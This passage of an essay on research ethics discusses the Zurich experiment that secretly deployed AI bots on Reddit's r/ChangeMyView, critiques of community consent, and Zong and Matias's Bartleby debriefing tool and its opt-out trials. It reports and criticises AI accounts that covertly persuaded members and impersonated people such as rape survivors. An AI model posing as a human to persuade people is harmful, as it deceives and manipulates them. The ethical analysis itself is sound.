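The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university's ethics board, which replied that the project had met its standards. On 26 April 2025, the moderators themselves told the forum's members about the experiment. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment, which it called "improper and highly unethical".

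The researchers argued that field experiments on the subject were seriously lacking and that they were helping society prepare for persuasion by AI. Notebookcheck quotes them as writing that the potential benefits "substantially outweigh its risks". The question was certainly worth studying, and warning the members might have spoiled the results, as in the Facebook study. That could justify not telling them in advance, but it does not explain why the researchers kept the experiment from the moderators, to whom they could have described it in confidence, as the *AppealMod* researchers did. The moderators would probably have refused, given their rule against undisclosed AI, and the researchers would then have had to find another design or another forum.

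CAT Lab's research director Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer, Matias and Ethan Zuckerman responded in the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). They write that the researchers wronged the people the AI may have manipulated and the marginalised groups it impersonated. They say the researchers also wronged r/ChangeMyView, by undermining it as a place for civil debate, and other scientists, by damaging public trust in research.

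The statement calls on ethics boards, journal editors and peer reviewers to be especially vigilant about research that uses generative AI. It also calls on regulators and technology companies to support transparency about experiments on the public, whoever conducts them, citing Minnesota's law on social media manipulation as an example. Gilbert and colleagues think companies are probably running many similar experiments with even less oversight. They also worry that companies will use the scandal as an excuse to shut out independent researchers, as they did after the Facebook study.

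The statement condemns the researchers for acting without the community's knowledge or consent, but neither of its requests would require community consent. Transparency could come after an experiment, when it is too late to refuse, and the Zurich researchers did eventually tell the moderators. Community consent also would not have addressed every wrong on the Coalition's list. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView could speak for their forum, but they had no authority to consent on behalf of rape survivors to an AI posing as one.

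### Harm to a whole community

Ethics review easily misses harms like the damage to r/ChangeMyView as a place for debate. Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the Individual* that the American rules protect individual research subjects quite well but were not designed to consider effects on a wider online community. A study can pose minimal risk to each person and still leave members less willing to trust one another. Members of r/ChangeMyView now have reason to wonder whether a stranger describing a painful experience is real.

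Zent and colleagues held nine workshops with people from four communities: Wikipedia; r/AskHistorians; CaringBridge, where patients and carers post health updates; and InTheRooms, for people recovering from addiction. Participants judged research largely by whether it helped or hindered the community's main purpose. Researchers can therefore ask a community a fairly specific question about how a study would affect that purpose. For example, a survey with harmless questions may still do harm if it gets in the way of a recovery meeting.

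The workshops also showed that communities often depend on one person or a small group to protect them from harmful research. Zent and colleagues call these people "guardians" and propose a framework, FACTORS, under which researchers would take on much of the work. Researchers would learn the community's norms, follow its rules, give something of value back and help sustain its resources. This would relieve volunteers who may otherwise face repeated research requests, but a small group would still often decide what the community will accept.

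All four communities had experience of research and were interested in collaborating. Zent and colleagues say that their framework suits well-intentioned research that shares a community's values, and is less suitable when the interests of researchers and the community fundamentally conflict. Community consent has the same limitation. The moderators of a forum that organises harassment would probably not approve a study of it, and it is hard to see why their refusal should stop the research.

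Matias also argues that involving the public can improve the quality of the science. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (2025), he and Megan Price, who directs the human rights research organisation HRDAG, recommend that people with direct experience of AI systems help to design evaluations, collect data and interpret the findings. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) gives the example of a project in which members of the public reviewed police records and identified sexual assaults that might otherwise have been recorded as improper searches.

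Matias and Price also argue that people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, can sometimes commit to a shared test and accept its outcome. They call this condition equipoise. Equipoise might help a divided community more than moderators' approval can, if both sides want an answer to the same question. The anti-feminists who came to disrupt the Reddit forum, for example, presumably did not want to learn how to make its newcomers feel welcome.

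## Debriefing participants and answering to them

The first-time commenters in the Reddit feminism study learned they had been in it only when Zong and Matias wrote to them afterwards. How far such a message can make up for not asking first depends on whether the researchers only observed people or also intervened. Researchers who only observed can delete what they collected. Zong and Matias suggest that debriefing might then be morally equivalent to consent, since researchers could leave the data unprocessed until people agree to its use. In a field experiment, researchers can delete the record of how a newcomer behaved after getting a private message, but the newcomer has still received the message. Zong and Matias therefore call debriefing one of the better alternatives for experiments when consent is not an option, but not an equivalent replacement.

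Even for observational studies, the equivalence holds only if researchers wait for participants to say yes. In debriefing with an opt-out, researchers normally keep the data of everyone who doesn't answer, which treats silence as agreement.

### Debriefing a whole community

CivilServant experiments end with a community debriefing, a public discussion of the results with the community studied. This suits experiments that randomise discussions instead of people. When the software posts a forum's rules at the top of a thread, it affects everyone who reads the thread, including people who never comment, so the researchers have no complete list of participants to contact. A public post can reach some of them, and members can criticise the study in front of one another. But readers can't learn from the discussion whether they were in the experiment, and it gives nobody a way to withdraw. People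 who have left the forum will probably miss it.

Researchers seem more willing to share results with the people they study than to give them a chance to opt out. In *Researcher Views and Practices around Informing, Getting Consent, and Sharing Research Outputs*, Proferes and Walker (2020) surveyed 52 researchers, most of whom worked with public Twitter data, about hypothetical tools. Of those who answered, 66 per cent would use a tool to share their findings with the users they had studied. Only 25 per cent would use one to notify people after collecting their data, and 16 per cent to ask for consent beforehand. Most of the others said "maybe".

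Some respondents worried that people who knew about the research would behave differently. Proferes and Walker reply that a reminder should hardly affect users who already understand that researchers may study their tweets, as defenders of the practice assume they do. If users did change their behavior, they presumably hadn't understood this. The sample probably leaned towards researchers who like thinking about ethics, so enthusiasm for notifying people may be lower across the field.

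### How Bartleby works

Zong and Matias built Bartleby partly to answer researchers who say that notifying thousands of people is impractical. They named it after the clerk in Herman Melville's story who "would prefer not to". A researcher loads each participant's username and study data into a database and writes the text of the messages and web pages. The participant then goes through three steps.

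1. The software sends a message that explains the purpose of the study and links to a website.
2. The login page gives more detail about the research question, the researchers and the reason for the message. The participant logs in with their Reddit or Twitter account, and Bartleby checks the username against the list of participants. Someone who received a forwarded link but was not in the study learns only that they were not in it.
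3. The debriefing page confirms that the person took part and describes what the researchers did. A table shows the data they hold on that person, with an explanation of why they needed it and how they will use it.

Participants can opt out by ticking a box below the table. They can change their mind until a stated deadline, which lets the researchers finish a publication without continually checking for withdrawals. The page also has instructions for following up on the results, contact details for the university's review board in case someone feels harmed, and, at the end, an optional survey about the study and the page.

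When someone opts out, Zong and Matias overwrite that person's entries in the dataset and keep only a record that a participant withdrew. They also mark the person in their mailing lists and other databases so they can exclude that person from later analyses and messages. Withdrawals can distort a study if one kind of participant leaves more often than another. If many anti-feminists withdrew from the Reddit study, for example, the remaining newcomers might look friendlier than the full group was.

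The deadline limits what the opt-out can do, because researchers may share a dataset years later for purposes nobody foresaw. In both of Zong and Matias's trials, everyone who used the website did so within a few days and never returned.

### Two trials and very few replies

The first trial followed a study of copyright enforcement on Twitter. Matias and his colleagues wanted to know whether people tweeted less after receiving a legal notice accusing them of copyright infringement. They collected 5,171,111 public posts by 9,818 accounts from the 23 days before and after each account received a notice, and compared the daily number of tweets.

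The researchers decided against a randomised experiment because assigning people to different levels of law enforcement could have exposed some of them to tens of thousands of dollars in penalties. They could not ask for consent beforehand because they did not control who would receive a notice. Asking afterwards might have reached only the people the notice had not scared away, which would have led the study to underestimate the damage. MIT's review board waived consent but required a debriefing.

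Between August and November 2019, Bartleby tried to contact a random sample of 4,766 of these accounts. Most Twitter users accepted private messages only from accounts they followed, so the software sent public tweets that mentioned each person by username. Anyone who looked at the debriefing account could see who had received a copyright notice. Zong and Matias judged the added risk small because public databases already listed the notices. But the tweets did make the information easier to come across, even though the procedure was meant to protect people.

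The second trial, in the summer of 2020, used private messages to debrief the participants in the Reddit feminism study. The percentages in the table are shares of the accounts that Bartleby reached.

| Study | Selected | Contacted | Logged in | Opted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter copyright | 4,766 | 3,631 | 3 (0.08%) | 1 (0.03%) |
| Reddit feminism | 1,342 | 1,177 | 10 (0.85%) | 3 (0.25%) |

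Nearly a quarter of the Twitter accounts had become unavailable before the debriefing. On Reddit, 22 people (1.9 per cent of those contacted) sent 23 direct replies to the invitation. More than twice as many people replied as logged in.

If Facebook had debriefed all 689,003 people in its emotional contagion study, about 190 would have opted out at the Twitter rate and about 1,760, or one in 400, at the Reddit rate. These figures are only illustrative. The Twitter rate rests on one person, so a second opt-out would have doubled it, and people who learned that Facebook had tried to alter their mood might have been much angrier than people whose tweets someone had counted. Still, these trials offer little support for avoiding debriefing out of fear of losing data.

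### Whether an unused opt-out protects anyone

Zong and Matias use two kinds of ethical theory to judge these results. Procedural ethics concerns whether researchers followed repeatable steps that protect individual choice, whatever the study is about. Substantive ethics concerns the study's aims and effects, and who holds power in it. A procedural critic of the Facebook study would point to the missing consent and debriefing. A substantive critic would ask about risks to mental health and whether anyone should try to influence moods on that scale, which a better consent or debriefing form would not settle.

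Zong and Matias argue that, in procedural terms, Bartleby protects people's autonomy even if nobody uses it. They imagine two collections of photographs for training facial recognition. In one, people get a reasonable chance to remove their pictures but nobody does, while in the other they never get the chance. Both collections end up complete, but only the people in the first had a choice. By the same standard, they write, a flood of complaints, a public scandal or the loss of their own research jobs would also have counted as procedural successes, because participants would have been holding them to account.

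The example is persuasive because it assumes the people in the first collection know about the offer. Zong and Matias accept that an invitation nobody sees is morally similar to one nobody sends, and they can't tell how many people saw theirs. Twitter's "quality filter" hid notifications of duplicate or apparently automated tweets, and thousands of nearly identical messages from a debriefing account look very much like spam. The filter would not have affected everyone, but its exact criteria were secret.

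In the Twitter study, the researchers expected copyright notices to drive people away from Twitter, and they gave this as a reason not to ask for consent afterwards. A debriefing tweet would also miss anyone who had left, so the people whom the notices had harmed most were probably the least likely to learn that they could withdraw.

Zong and Matias believe that the low response reflects what participants wanted, because both studies carried little risk. That may be right, but the response would be just as low if people never saw the message. Four of the 13 people who logged in across the two trials opted out. Those 13 were probably more bothered than the average participant, and they are a tiny sample, but it is still hard to conclude that the others were content because they didn't respond.

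To consider the people who never responded, Zong and Matias use the philosopher David Enoch's distinction between two concerns about autonomy. The first, sovereignty, is that people should control the choices that affect them. The second, non-alienation, is that nobody should act against a person's deepest commitments. A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient for permission, but can still wrong the patient by giving a treatment the patient's religion forbids.

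An unanswered message does nothing to protect a participant's sovereignty, since nobody knows what that person would have chosen. Non-alienation is less of a problem in the Twitter study, because counting someone's tweets is unlikely to violate their deep commitments. But this would have been equally true if Bartleby had sent no messages. The study's harmlessness is what protects the silent participants, so Enoch's distinction does not support the claim about unused opt-outs.

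The Reddit study is a harder case, because making a feminist forum more welcoming could go against an anti-feminist's deepest commitments. Zong and Matias respond by repeating their doubtful claim that anyone who comments accepts the forum's governance.

More debriefing could also make each message less effective. Companies run so many experiments that if every experimenter wrote to every participant, most people would soon stop reading. Zong and Matias acknowledge this problem and call for more research into collective ways of managing consent. An opt-out is still better than nothing, which is what participants in non-consented research usually get.

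### The complaints about moderators

In the 23 replies on Reddit, some participants thanked the researchers and others swore at them. Many of the replies were really addressed to the forum's moderators, whom the participants did not distinguish from the researchers. Several people the moderators had banned complained about their treatment.

These messages didn't require the researchers to withdraw anyone from the study, because their writers were objecting to the moderators' power and not to the research. Zong and Matias still call the messages substantively essential. The researchers had relied on the moderators to consent on the community's behalf, and these participants denied that the moderators used their power legitimately. A count of opt-outs would have missed that objection.

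The messages reached the researchers after the experiment, too late to affect its design. They could still inform the next study, for instance by prompting researchers to consult banned members as well as moderators, but the debriefing procedure doesn't require anyone to do that.

### What people want from researchers

Scott Desposato, a political scientist, found in 2018 that adding a debriefing to a study conducted without consent did not significantly change how acceptable people considered it. Clearer benefits made people more willing to take part, but did not make up for the trust researchers lost by not asking for consent. These findings count against the hope that software like Bartleby will calm the public, but they are less of a problem for Zong and Matias's procedural argument, since people can be entitled to know about a study even if learning about it doesn't make them like it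 more.

A later survey seems at first to point the other way. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments*, asked 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit how much nine features of a study affected their concern about it. Participants' awareness of the study came first, ahead of features such as the purpose of the research. Of the respondents, 38.3 per cent rated awareness extremely important, compared with 21.2 per cent for the type of data and 11.2 per cent for the length of data collection.

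But "awareness" can mean being asked beforehand or being told later, and Straub and colleagues interpret the answers as concern about both. People who mainly want to be asked will not be satisfied with being told afterward, which would fit Desposato's result. The respondents also read descriptions of four published experiments, which used methods such as private messages and public replies, and on average found them somewhat acceptable. Liberals were more accepting than conservatives, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. A researcher who debriefs participants should therefore expect different groups to react differently to the same study.

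### When debriefing is dangerous

Debriefing also reveals the researchers' identities to participants. Kevin Munger, who later worked with Matias on the Upworthy archive, ran an experiment on Twitter to reduce racist harassment and did not debrief the harassers, citing their "demonstrated propensity for online harassment". Other researchers have withheld debriefing from chatroom users who had made clear they wanted to be left alone.

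Zong and Matias accept that debriefing can do more harm than good in such cases. The danger of online abuse is greatest for researchers from marginalised groups. Before contacting the feminism forum's participants, some of whom had come to disrupt it, the team discussed the risks and removed their own personal information from the internet.

The exception is reasonable, but researchers could easily stretch it. People likely to be furious about an experiment may be dangerous, or they may have good reason to be furious, and the researchers are poorly placed to decide which. An outside reviewer could at least ask whether a message from an institutional account, without the researchers' names, would be safe enough.

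### Who holds researchers to account

Bartleby's page gives the address of a review board for participants who want to take a complaint beyond the researchers. The board received no complaints about either trial. In *Enabling Independent Research Without Unleashing Ethics Disasters*, Lukito, Matias and Gilbert (2023) explain why such boards are not enough. They wrote after Twitter began charging at least $42,000 a month for access to its data, which led researchers to look for other ways to collect it. They saw a risk of another global scandal like the one caused by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook users' data.

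Review boards struggle to keep up with new technology, and many studies of public data are exempt from their review. Lukito and colleagues' main concern is that journalists, activists and citizen scientists usually have no board to apply to, so a rule requiring board approval for all research on platforms would shut them out. Such a rule would protect some people from bad research, but it would also shield companies from much good research.

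From interviews with dozens of journalists, academics and people in civil society, they identified four tactics that all three groups already use:

- They remember that data describe human lives, and consider the context and who might be hurt.
- Where consent is difficult, they give people more control or awareness, for example by offering an opt-out or sharing results with a community.
- They protect data by anonymising it and limiting who can use it.
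- They try to set standards before a scandal forces them to.

The second of these covers both Bartleby and community debriefing. Lukito and colleagues also recommend including affected communities in new research projects and paying them for their time. They don't want everyone to have a veto, because researchers sometimes have good reason to study powerful public figures who would rather avoid scrutiny.

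The article's recommendations don't really resolve its question of what will ensure that researchers face consequences for abusing their power. They call for safeguards that work across all three sectors, but don't specify who would enforce them. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub proposes citizen juries and community advisory boards that would comment on experiments in advance. These would give the public a say before anyone is exposed, which debriefing can't do, but they too would need some power to stop a study.

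The US government has considered writing guidelines of its own. In December 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, asked for comments on research with "pervasive data", which its *Ethical Guidelines for Research Using Pervasive Data* (2024) defines as data about people gathered through online services. Much of this research falls outside the government's existing ethics guidelines, according to *Ethical Research with Online/Pervasive Data*, NTIA's notice for a public listening session. *Excavating awareness and power in data science* (Shilton, Moss and colleagues, 2021), a manifesto that CAT Lab's Sarah Gilbert co-wrote, had already connected participants' ignorance of such research with its ties to corporate data collection.

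CAT Lab sent NTIA its recommendations for the guidelines on 15 January 2025, the day the consultation closed. Digital Policy Alert's *NTIA ethical guidelines for research with pervasive data* lists the agency as processing the responses since then. Researchers outside government took up some of the work. *Ethical Use of Pervasive Data for Research* (2025), from IDDP, a George Washington University institute, lists actions for universities, civil society and funders. The council that drew up the list studied the disagreements among the comments.

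NTIA proposed only non-binding guidelines. These could help careful researchers whose review boards have no useful advice about online data, and could reach journalists and activists who have no board, but they would do little to restrain careless researchers. The Zurich researchers' advice from their ethics committee was also non-binding, and they ran their secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView anyway.
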